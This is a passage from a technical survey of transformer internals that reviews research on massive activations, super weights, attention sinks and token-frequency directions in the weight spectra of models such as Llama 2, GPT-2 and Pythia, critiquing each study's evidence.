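Wang and colleagues approximated a whole layer as linear. They replaced the gate and up matrices and the nonlinearity with a single best-fit linear map, and assumed that each token attends only to itself. They call the leading left singular vector of the resulting layer map, its main output direction, the singular defect direction.

In Llama 2 7B, token vectors with a norm above 500, collected across all layers from 1,000 rows of WikiText, are only 3.1 degrees apart on average. The singular defect direction of layer 2 is 6.05 degrees from the average of these vectors, and that of layer 31 is 2.93 degrees from it. These layers contain the step-up and step-down blocks, so the two papers identify the same two layers using different methods. The layers in between hardly change these vectors, and the leading directions of those layers are far from the average.

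They then took the singular value decomposition of the fitted feed-forward map of layer 2 and passed each reading direction through the real block. Only the leading direction produced an output with a very large norm. This is good evidence for a single trigger, because the test used the real nonlinear block. If the fitted map is mainly the effect of one hidden unit, its leading reading direction should be close to $s$, and its leading writing direction should be the pattern of the massive channels. Those channels average 2,557 and −1,507, so the writing direction, scaled to unit length, should have two large entries of about 0.86 and −0.51.

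Removing the component along the trigger direction before the block eliminated the tokens with very large norms, but the model then produced random text. The trigger direction changes very little with fine-tuning. It is nearly the same in Llama 2 7B and its chat and programming versions, while the direction in Llama 3 8B is almost perpendicular to it. Wang and colleagues use the direction to identify which model another model was derived from. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions before and after instruction tuning. Features tied to a model's subject matter would be more likely to change with fine-tuning.

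To explain how the large-norm tokens disappear, Wang and colleagues write the layer's map as $I + R$, where $I$ is the identity. The layer cancels a token $x$ if $Rx \approx -x$, which means that $x$ is close to an eigenvector of $R$ with an eigenvalue near −1. In layer 31, they found an eigenvector of $R$ that is close to the shared direction and has a relatively large negative eigenvalue.

The linear picture omits the division in RMSNorm. A linear map would remove three times as much from a token that is three times as long. But after RMSNorm, tokens with lengths of 3,044 and 933, the lengths of the two pairs of massive values, are almost the same, so one quadratic form would write nearly the same correction for both. To cancel both, the block would have to use differences in the small remaining coordinates, or other blocks would have to contribute. This may be why some models have several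 step-down blocks.

### Which of these weights would be spikes

The down matrix of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. If most of its entries are noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the random edge is at $169\sigma$, and a single weight produces a spike only if it is larger than about $82\sigma$. A super weight could therefore be much larger than the other entries without producing a spike. Several super weights in the same column can produce one together. In a 3,072 × 8,192 matrix, the shape of Phi-3 mini's, the threshold is about $71\sigma$, and three weights of $45\sigma$ in one column would exceed it because their combined norm is about $78\sigma$.

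The published activations suggest how large the Llama 2 super weight is compared with the rest of its column. A hidden unit adds its column, multiplied by the unit's output, to the hidden state. In the hidden state that contains the value 2,622, only about 400 of some 40,000 values are above 1.1, so at least 90% of the coordinates on the token with that value are below 1.1. The block probably added no more than 1 or 2 to most of them. If one unit produced most of the block's output, its weight for the massive channel must be over 1,000 times larger than most of the other weights in its column.

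This could be true in two ways. If the other weights have the usual size, the super weight is over $1{,}000\sigma$ and produces a spike about six times the edge. If the rest of the column is nearly empty, a super weight of $10\sigma$ would be enough and might not produce a spike. Yu and colleagues found that some harmless weights in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight, which makes the nearly empty column more likely. Reading column 7890 (counting from zero) of the down matrix in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B would show which case holds.

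| Structure | Entrywise outlier? | Spike? |
|---|---|---|
| Super weight in the down matrix | Yes | Only if larger than about $82\sigma$, or combined with others |
| Unusually long row in the gate or up matrix | Not necessarily | Yes, if over 1.62 times the usual length |
| Nearly parallel gate and up rows | No | No |
| Singular defect direction | No | Not in itself |

The thresholds apply to matrices with the shape of Llama 2 7B's. Parallel gate and up rows can't be detected from either matrix alone, but comparing the two rows for every hidden unit would find them easily, because two unrelated rows of 4,096 entries have a cosine of about 0.016. The singular defect direction is a singular vector of a map fitted to the whole layer, so a weight matrix has a corresponding spike only if the singular vector for one of its own large singular values has the same direction.

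Staats and colleagues found spikes in the gate and up matrices of Llama 3.1 8B but little departure from randomness in its down matrices. This would fit if the gate and up matrices have long rows and the super weights in the down matrices are too small to produce spikes, although the paper does not report results for the step-up block separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list the massive channels of Llama 3 8B as 788, 1384 and 4062. Coordinate 4055, which has a band in 30 of the model's output matrices, is not on that list, so its band has some other cause.

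### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues either set massive activations to zero or replaced them with their averages over 100 texts. They made the change only in the layer where the activations first appear and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Change | Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
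|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did not affect performance. The massive values also vary little between texts, with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the mean in the 7B model and 1.1% in the 13B model. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the massive values act as fixed biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

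The replacement result is the clearest evidence that massive activations are mechanical structure, but it applies only to their values. The replacement left them on the same tokens, so a model could still use them to tell first tokens and delimiters from the rest. After normalisation, a token with a massive activation is nearly the same vector in every text, which lets it become an attention sink. Setting the massive values to zero would make the token's other coordinates many times larger after RMSNorm, so later blocks would receive a very different input.

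### Robustness to small changes in the input

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations make a network more stable. A network with simple on-off units divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. A very large coordinate can move an input far from the boundaries of its region, so a small change to the input is less likely to switch any unit on or off.

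They tested this by zeroing the largest activations in an image model (ViT Tiny), a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M. The table shows accuracy, the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker slightly alters the input, and the number of unit boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of the input.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged predictions | Boundaries nearby |
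|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 at random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| Small GPT | 4 at random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 12 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 at random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

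The results are consistent with the proposal, but they don't show that massive activations serve to make the model robust. Removing the largest values also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and a damaged model may be less stable for many reasons. The random control does not address this, because it removes much smaller values. Replacing the large values with their averages, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

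In Pythia 1.4B, large activations and robustness appear at about the same time during training, but this is only a correlation. Fahradyan and colleagues found extreme values on every token in both the small GPT and Pythia, so by the definitions used here these activations are at least partly outlier dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that in Pythia the vectors for the first token and the full stop are much longer than those for other tokens, so Pythia may have both massive activations and outlier dimensions.

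The mathematical argument covers fully connected networks without normalisation or attention. With RMSNorm, no input to a block can be longer than $\sqrt d$, which limits how far a large coordinate can move it from a boundary. Normalisation could still provide stability by shrinking disturbances. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector is about 20 times longer than an ordinary token's after layer 2, so RMSNorm would shrink a small disturbance to its other coordinates about 20 times as much. This would protect only the few tokens that have massive activations, and Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether these activations make models like Llama 2 more robust.

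## Attention sinks and the query and key matrices

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from later tokens, whatever its content. In GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text give the first position 56% of their attention, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). An even spread would give it about 3%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say a head has a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average. By this definition, 46% of the heads in their baseline 7B model have a sink.

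The sink is usually the first token. To separate the effect of the position from that of the start-of-text marker, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to position 16. A sink formed there, and another formed at the first position. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stopped a later token in Llama 2 7B from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink too.

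### A nearly constant key

Massive activations explain how this can happen, because RMSNorm turns a token that has them into nearly the same vector in every text. In Llama 2 7B, the average values of the two massive channels have magnitudes of about 55 and 32 after RMSNorm, where the largest possible magnitude is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The smaller pair of massive values becomes 55 and 33. The other coordinates are close to zero.

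A head's key is then a combination of a few columns of its key matrix. With $\tilde h$ for the normalised vector, $C$ for the set of massive channels and $W_K e_i$ for column $i$,

$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\tilde h \approx \sum_{i\in C}\tilde h_i\,W_K e_i$$

The coefficients hardly change between prompts, so the key hardly changes either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink keys usually occupy only one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on Llama 2, image tokens that act as sinks also have massive activations in the same two channels.

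A fixed key becomes a sink when most queries point towards it. In this model, the score between a query $q$ and a key $k$ is $q\cdot k/\sqrt{128}$. Suppose a token can attend to 100 tokens, of which 99 score 0 and the sink scores higher by a fixed amount. The table shows the resulting attention, both in this case and when one of the 99 instead scores 8 because it matches the query.

| Sink's score | Attention to sink, no match | Attention to sink, one match | Attention to the match |
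|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 4.6% | 92.4% |
| 7 | 91.7% | 26.3% | 71.4% |

With a score of 5, the sink receives most of the attention when no other token is relevant and almost none when there is a match. A head with a sink can therefore still do useful work on some tokens.

The first token can attract high attention without having a long key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) and *SinkRouter* (2026) both report that first-token keys are shorter than other keys, so the high scores must come from the angle between query and key. Sinks also appear in models that normalise queries and keys before the dot product, which largely removes length as an explanation. *ValueDiff* (2026) measured two such models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, where the first token receives 41% and 20% of the attention from later tokens, respectively. The cosine between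 its key and the average of the other keys is 0.18 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. As expected, the sink is stronger in the model where its key is more distinct, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Llama uses rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that grow with position, quickly for some pairs and very slowly for others. For a sink to work at every distance, its key must lie mostly in the slow pairs. Otherwise, the score would swing between positive and negative as the distance from the sink grew.

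*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that sinks appear only in the layers after massive activations begin, and treats the sinks as a consequence of those activations. That may be true of standard models, but sinks can also form in other ways. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, yet the share of heads with a sink rose to 61%.

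### What the spectra should show

The argument that query and key matrices must have large singular values whose reading directions lie on the massive channels is weaker than it looks, and it differs for the two matrices.

An attention sink does not need a long column in the key matrix. RMSNorm gives every token's input the same length, so a random key matrix would give massive and ordinary tokens keys of about the same length. Training could still lengthen the column, because the first token of every text updates the key matrix along almost the same input direction, and these updates can add up.

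The learned gains are another reason to expect long columns. Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalised vector in the third layer of Llama 2 7B, just after the step-up block. Coordinate 2533 had a size of 1.26, compared with an average of 0.005 across coordinates. Without a gain, coordinate 2533 would be about 55 or 33, depending on which of the two massive values it holds, so its gain must be roughly 0.02 or 0.04. If ordinary gains are a few tenths, as in GPT-2 medium, this coordinate needs a column about ten times the usual length to have its full effect. That may be why it has a band in all 32 query matrices and 12 of the key matrices.

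In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a column ten times the usual length would produce a singular value about five times the largest expected from a comparable random matrix, with a reading direction almost exactly along coordinate 2533. Multiplying the gain into the matrix would shrink the column and could remove this outlier, so it is worth computing the spectrum both with and without the gains.

Ordinary tokens do most of the attending but have no massive activations, so the shared direction in their queries must come from something else they have in common. In GPT-2 it comes largely from a learned query bias, a constant vector added to every query. Llama has no such bias, so its query matrix has to produce the direction from a component that is nearly the same on most tokens, and an outlier dimension would be a natural source. A spike in the query matrix could then lie on an outlier dimension even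 though the sink's key comes from the massive channels.

### Measurements in trained models

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. For each head in the third layer of Llama 2 7B, they took the singular value decomposition of the query matrix and compared its leading direction in the head's 128-dimensional space with the first token's key (two random directions in that space have a cosine of only about 0.07 in size). They also counted the share of tokens whose query has a positive dot product with that key. Heads with strong alignment had a share near 100%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

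This is good evidence that the largest singular value of some query matrices helps produce the attention sink. If $u_1$ lies along the sink's key and nearly every query has a positive product with it, then $v_1\cdot x$ probably has the same sign on nearly every token. The piece then acts largely as an offset, which is mechanical structure. But the test does not examine $v_1$, which determines the residual-stream coordinates the matrix reads, and it does not decompose the key matrix. The claim that these spikes read from the massive channels is therefore an inference.

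Ran-Milo and colleagues have causal evidence about the key matrix from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The score from token $i$ to token $j$ contains the term $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$, where $b_Q$ is the query bias. This term is the same for every $i$, so it raises or lowers token $j$'s score for all later tokens. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position's embedding into a vector with massive activations, and the key computed from that vector aligns closely with $b_Q$. Ran-Milo and colleagues modified the model and measured attention to the first position on 300 texts drawn from reviews, mathematics problems and code.

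| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set three random key columns to zero | 0.563 |
| Set the key columns of the three massive coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position's embedding with the second's | 0.017 |

Three of the key matrix's 768 columns account for about a third of the sink. The rest must come through other coordinates, or from score terms that don't depend on those columns. The experiment shows that the columns for the massive channels contribute to the sink, but it doesn't show that they are long enough to produce a spike.

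In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) compressed Phi-3 Medium by writing each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one. When they deleted the low-rank parts of the query, key and value matrices in layer 2, the sinks disappeared in the head they show. They infer that low-rank terms create the sinks. But the low-rank parts also contain much else, and they do not compare this with deleting an equally large part of some other kind.

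Position embeddings aside, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. A spike in this product (one dominant singular value), or a large activation along a direction the product reads, is enough to create a sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. The heads that learned a sink had a spike in the product. This is consistent with the spike controlling when the head uses the sink, but the evidence comes from a toy model with 64 dimensions, and they did not repeat the measurement on a language model.

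### What sinks are for

Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head cannot simply decline to attend. One view is that a sink lets it do nothing: the head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Fesser and colleagues make the condition exact. If a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, its output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value vector satisfies

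$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 10, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.63.

In a version of Fesser and colleagues' toy task where some tokens needed no update, those tokens gave the sink 99.3% of their attention and the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector was 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting it to zero changed nothing, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.50. In the large vision transformer DINOv2-G, however, they found two kinds of sink. Some, mostly in the early and middle layers, have very short value vectors. Others, mostly in deeper layers, have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to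 them, which they call a broadcast.

Llama 2's weights fit the first kind. Coordinate 2533 has a band in only one of the 32 value matrices. The query, key and value matrices share the same RMSNorm gains, so a tiny gain with no long column to offset it would make the sink's value small. The band counts suggest that the value is small but don't prove it, because they leave out the lengths of the columns. Further support comes from training language models with a gate that lets each head scale down its own output, which removes most sinks.

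Zhang, Khan and Papyan think sinks at later tokens label stretches of text. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive the same added vector, which later layers can use to tell one stretch from another. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens in a late layer still cluster by the sink they attended to earlier. If so, these sinks broadcast information to the tokens that attend to them. For first-token sinks, the three still think that heads attend to them in order to do nothing.

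Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too alike. They support this with theory and with experiments in which context length, depth and how documents are packed into training sequences all influence the sinks. Their explanation is compatible with the do-nothing view, since a head that adds nothing does no mixing, but it explains the benefit of sinks at the level of the whole network.

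Sun, Canziani and colleagues favour a bias towards short-range dependence as the explanation for attention sinks. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they varied which positions counted towards the training loss.

| Positions counted in the loss | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
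| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts for every model, and the last two models were never trained to make predictions at such early positions. Those models may still use sinks at position 3,000. Their largest activations were two to ten times those of the baseline, which suggests that some token still has a special role. Measuring sinks at the positions where these models were trained to predict would show whether they use them.

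The view that massive activations regulate gradients has the least direct support here. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites it among the arguments that the activations serve a function, but does not test it. It is plausible because the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the vector's length, so a first token whose vector is 20 times longer than the others passes back gradients about 20 times smaller. A sink receives gradients from many later tokens and might benefit from this reduction. In that case, the massive activation would protect the sink rather than cause it.

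Vemula gave a model a separate channel for its final answer, to test whether massive activations would then become unnecessary. An extreme coordinate appeared in the new channel, with values on the start token 3.4 times its average, and Vemula takes this as evidence that models need the feature. But the same coordinate was already extreme in the working stream, which is copied into the channel through a map initialized as the identity, so the model may have just copied it. In the standard model of the same size, the most extreme coordinate was about as large on the start token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it was an outlier dimension and not a massive activation.

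## Token frequency in the embedding and unembedding matrices

The unembedding matrix $W$ seems the easiest place to check whether large singular values are meaningful, because each of its $V$ rows corresponds to one vocabulary token. The row $w_t$ has length $d$, the number of residual-stream coordinates, and token $t$ gets the score $w_t\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final vector after normalisation. Each component of the singular value decomposition maps one direction of $h$ to a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, so we can list the tokens whose scores it raises most. However, the largest component may have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

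### The average row

Let $\mu$ be the average of the rows. Multiplying $W^\top$ by the unit vector whose $V$ entries all equal $1/\sqrt V$ gives $\sqrt V\,\mu$. No unit vector can come out longer than the largest singular value, so

$$s_1 \ge \sqrt V\,\|\mu\|$$

In current models $\sqrt V$ is several hundred, and even a small shared component in the rows produces a large singular value. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a model of width two:

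$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average row is (3, 0), and the singular values are 6 and 2. The component with singular value 6 adds $3h_1$ to all four scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this component never changes a probability, and the predictions come entirely from the other component. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) uses the same fact to find neurons with little direct effect on the output. It measures how much each neuron's contribution to the scores varies across the vocabulary, because a nearly constant contribution barely changes the probabilities.

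Training can create such an offset even though the loss doesn't depend on it. The gradient of the loss with respect to row $w_t$ is $(p_t-y_t)\,h$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of token $t$ and $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both $p_t$ and $y_t$ sum to one over the vocabulary, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero, and plain gradient descent would leave $\mu$ where it started. Adam does move $\mu$, because it updates weights with tiny but steady gradients about as fast as the rest. A token that is almost never the correct answer has such a gradient, which nearly always points along $h$, so its row drifts away from the average $h$. Most tokens are rare, so most rows should drift the same way, while the rows of common tokens should not. If so, the top singular direction is both an offset and a frequency axis. This argument covers only models with a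 separate unembedding matrix. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as Gemma does, gradients from the input side also move $\mu$.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) gives the top singular values for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-120B. By the bound, each $s_1$ gives an upper limit on $\|\mu\|$. The paper also reports, for each model, the mean and spread of a score that sums the absolute values of a row's components along all $d$ singular directions. A row is at least as long as its score divided by $\sqrt d$, so these statistics can be used to estimate how long the rows are.

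| Model | Rows | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Ceiling on $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | Typical row length, at least | Energy in the top piece, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 135.43 | 22.88 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 409.66 | 107.16 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 21.76 | 11.44 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 6% |

In Qwen, a shared component of 0.35 in rows of length 0.76 or more would account for the whole top singular value, and individual rows would still differ considerably. These sizes for the shared component are only upper bounds. Miyashita doesn't report $\mu$, which can be computed in one line of code.

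### Reading tokens off the singular vectors

Miyashita lists the 20 tokens with the highest entries in each of the first 30 left singular vectors of each matrix and concludes that the vectors are interpretable semantic subspaces that reflect the training data. He proposes using the method as a safety check before releasing a model, partly because the lists for some of Qwen's vectors include words he considers unfit to print.

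The tokens listed for the top vector of GPT-OSS-120B include punctuation, "in", "and", "the", "a", "to" and "for". Miyashita interprets this as syntactic structure. Token frequency explains the list at least as well, since these are the most common tokens in English text and code.

The list also omits the most negative entries of $u_i$, because Miyashita's code prints only the largest positive ones. The sign of $u_i$ is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the piece $s_iu_iv_i^\top$ unchanged. If the top piece is mostly an offset, nearly all entries of $u_1$ have the same sign, so the printed tokens have either the most or the least of the shared component, depending on which sign the software returns. Under the drift argument, GPT-OSS's commas and articles would be the tokens with the least. Printing the tokens at both ends, with each token's count in a large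 corpus, would show which case holds.

The highest-ranking tokens in Gemma's top vector are words spelled with the long s, a letter form that printers stopped using around 1800, such as old spellings of "myself", "pleasure" and "house". Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised historical books. The rows of these tokens are almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89, and largely the same tokens rank highest in the fifth and sixth vectors.

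Tokens that training hardly touched would also be expected to have near-parallel rows, because they all receive almost the same gradient and nothing separates them. Miyashita makes this point about glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text, and suggests that their rows all point in the same "garbage" direction. Other vectors in Gemma's list contain "Personendaten" and "GEBURTSDATUM", labels from a metadata template on German Wikipedia, and "AssemblyCulture", which comes from automatically generated code. Such strings are common in raw web text, so a tokenizer could easily pick them up, but a cleaned training set would probably contain few of them. I think this makes a cluster of rare tokens only slightly more likely than a cluster of important ones, because a large archive of old books would also put long-s words in the vocabulary.

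 Token counts from a corpus that resembles Gemma's training data would settle it.

Miyashita also scores how coherent each list is, by averaging the cosines between the rows of its top tokens. Every row contains $\mu$, which the score doesn't subtract, so even unrelated tokens tend to score above zero. If the rows have similar lengths, the average cosine between two random rows is at most about the share of energy in the top piece, which is 0.43 for Gemma, 0.21 for Qwen and 0.06 for GPT-OSS. The average scores over 30 vectors are 0.39, 0.25 and 0.14, in the same order. Gemma's average could therefore come entirely from $\mu$, but its individual scores near 0.9 could not.

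Further down the spectrum, many lists group tokens by their form. Among GPT-OSS's first 20 vectors, one lists words in capitals (INTERNAL, VALID, RESULT), which Miyashita describes as formal specification vocabulary, and others list fragments that begin with an underscore, a hyphen or a full stop. Some lists appear to group tokens by meaning. GPT-OSS's twentieth contains "affiliate", "ecommerce", "advertiser", "Etsy" and "Joomla", and one of Gemma's contains adverbs such as "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably". The GPT-OSS vector has a singular value of 5.07, less than a quarter of the largest in its matrix, and the Gemma vector has one of 35.52, less than a tenth of the largest in its matrix.

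### The frequency direction

Softmax itself predicts that unembedding rows should encode frequency. The log-probability of token $t$ is $w_t\cdot h$ minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, average this over many contexts and get

$$\log \bar p_t \approx w_t\cdot\bar h - B$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the token's average predicted probability, $\bar h$ is the average final vector and $B$ is a constant. The approximation swaps a logarithm and an average, and it works well when the scores don't vary too widely. A model whose average predictions match the language has $\bar p_t$ close to the token's frequency, so $\bar h$ is a frequency direction: moving along it orders the tokens by how common they are.

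Cho and colleagues tested this by regressing $-\log\bar p_t$ on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.89 in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.88 in GPT-J, compared with about 0.001 for random targets. In Pythia and GPT-J, which have separate input and output matrices, regressing on the rows of the input embedding matrix gave 0.81 and 0.66. The softmax argument doesn't apply to the input matrix, so the link there must have another source. It may be that a row of the input matrix receives a gradient only when its token occurs, which leaves the rows for rare tokens close to their starting values.

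Because the relation follows almost directly from softmax, the high fit is weak evidence that models have a special mechanism for frequency. It is more informative that almost all of the directions that correlate strongly with output probability are among the top principal components of the matrix. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average row first, so frequency is a leading direction even without that average. Only a few of the original coordinates are strongly linked to output probability, and Cho and colleagues could zero 30% to 40% of the coordinates, starting with the most weakly linked, without much change in the generated text.

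They also moved a token's row along the fitted direction to raise or lower its probability by a target factor of up to 20. Without the edit, the probability would miss the target by a factor of 3.0 on average. After it, the miss was a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, so the method works well in two of the three models. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the rows predict tokens' corpus frequencies very early, before the weights have moved far towards their final values.

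### Outlier dimensions that favour common tokens

The average vector $\bar h$ is large in coordinates that have a large value with a constant sign on most inputs, so outlier dimensions are the obvious candidates. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied these dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They then had each model predict the next token with those coordinates set to zero.

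| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, set to zero | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
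| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 points and makes the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changes accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Keeping only the outlier dimensions makes the predictions less varied. Pythia then predicts 195 different tokens, and "the" accounts for 15,272 of the 50,000 predictions.

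To find out how this works, Macocco and colleagues split each token's score into two sums,

$$w_t\cdot h=\sum_{i\in O} w_{ti}h_i+\sum_{i\notin O} w_{ti}h_i$$

where $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. One might expect the outlier part to favour "the" only where "the" is a sensible next word. Instead, in Pythia it adds about 5 to the score of "the" even in contexts where the model goes on to predict "States". Taken alone, a bonus of 5 multiplies a token's odds against one that gets no bonus by about 150. "States" wins in those contexts because the other 5,084 coordinates add more to its score than the outlier dimensions add to "the". The outlier dimensions therefore act as a fixed bias towards common words, and the rest of the vector overrides it when the context calls for something else. This is mechanical structure that happens to sit in the most extreme coordinates of the model.

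OPT and Gemma don't fit this account. Their few outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour, and removing them has little effect. StableLM loses 19 points without its outlier dimensions, but it then predicts far fewer distinct tokens, so those dimensions don't simply push it towards common words.

Macocco and colleagues also looked at which weights produce these values, and found some of the most direct evidence linking large singular values to outlier dimensions. They decomposed the last layer's down matrix in Pythia 12B and marked the entries of each leading writing direction that were more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the top direction, 4 of the 7 marked entries belong to outlier dimensions, and in the second, 25 of 43 do. Outlier dimensions make up 0.7% of the coordinates, so we would expect about 0.05 and 0.3 by chance. The final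 LayerNorm also contributes, because 20 of its 39 most extreme biases belong to outlier dimensions and a bias adds the same amount on every token.

The pattern holds in most of the other models, though in StableLM the link is clearest in the LayerNorm gains. Macocco and colleagues did not compare the singular values with the edge expected for a random matrix, but they saw similar overlap across many of the leading directions. They did not decompose the unembedding matrix, so they did not test whether a leading reading direction has large entries at the same coordinates. They found, however, that its columns at outlier dimensions correlate with token frequency, positively or negatively, much more strongly than its other columns do.

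Pythia learns to favour common words before it develops the outlier dimensions that later help it do so. After 500 updates, it has one outlier dimension and already predicts "the", "that" and "and" too often. By 4,000 updates it has 38, of which only 11 are among the final 36, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. By 64,000 updates, removing the outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' finding that frequency appears early in the output rows, and suggests that outlier dimensions take over a function the model already performs.

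### Frequency in BERT's outlier dimensions

The earlier paper *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed that token frequency drives outlier dimensions. It found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the values in these dimensions correlates with how often the token at that position occurs in the pretraining data. The dimensions also help direct many tokens' attention to BERT's special tokens, which links them to attention sinks.

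Puccetti and colleagues measured the frequency of the token the model is reading, whereas the later work by Macocco and colleagues measured the frequency of the token it predicts. Macocco and colleagues also note that BERT tended to predict more common words after its outlier dimensions were removed, the opposite of what they found in their own experiments. BERT fills in hidden words using context from both sides, so its outlier dimensions may have a different function.

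Frequency doesn't explain all of BERT's outlier dimensions equally well. Puccetti and colleagues describe two types: some matter most in the middle layers, where the correlation with frequency peaks, and others matter increasingly towards the final layers, where it weakens. They conclude that outliers are caused by the skewed distribution of words in text, not by the transformer architecture. Skewed text may explain why models need a large frequency signal, but Caples and Neuhaus's comparison of optimisers suggests that Adam concentrates that signal in single coordinates.

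### Token-frequency neurons

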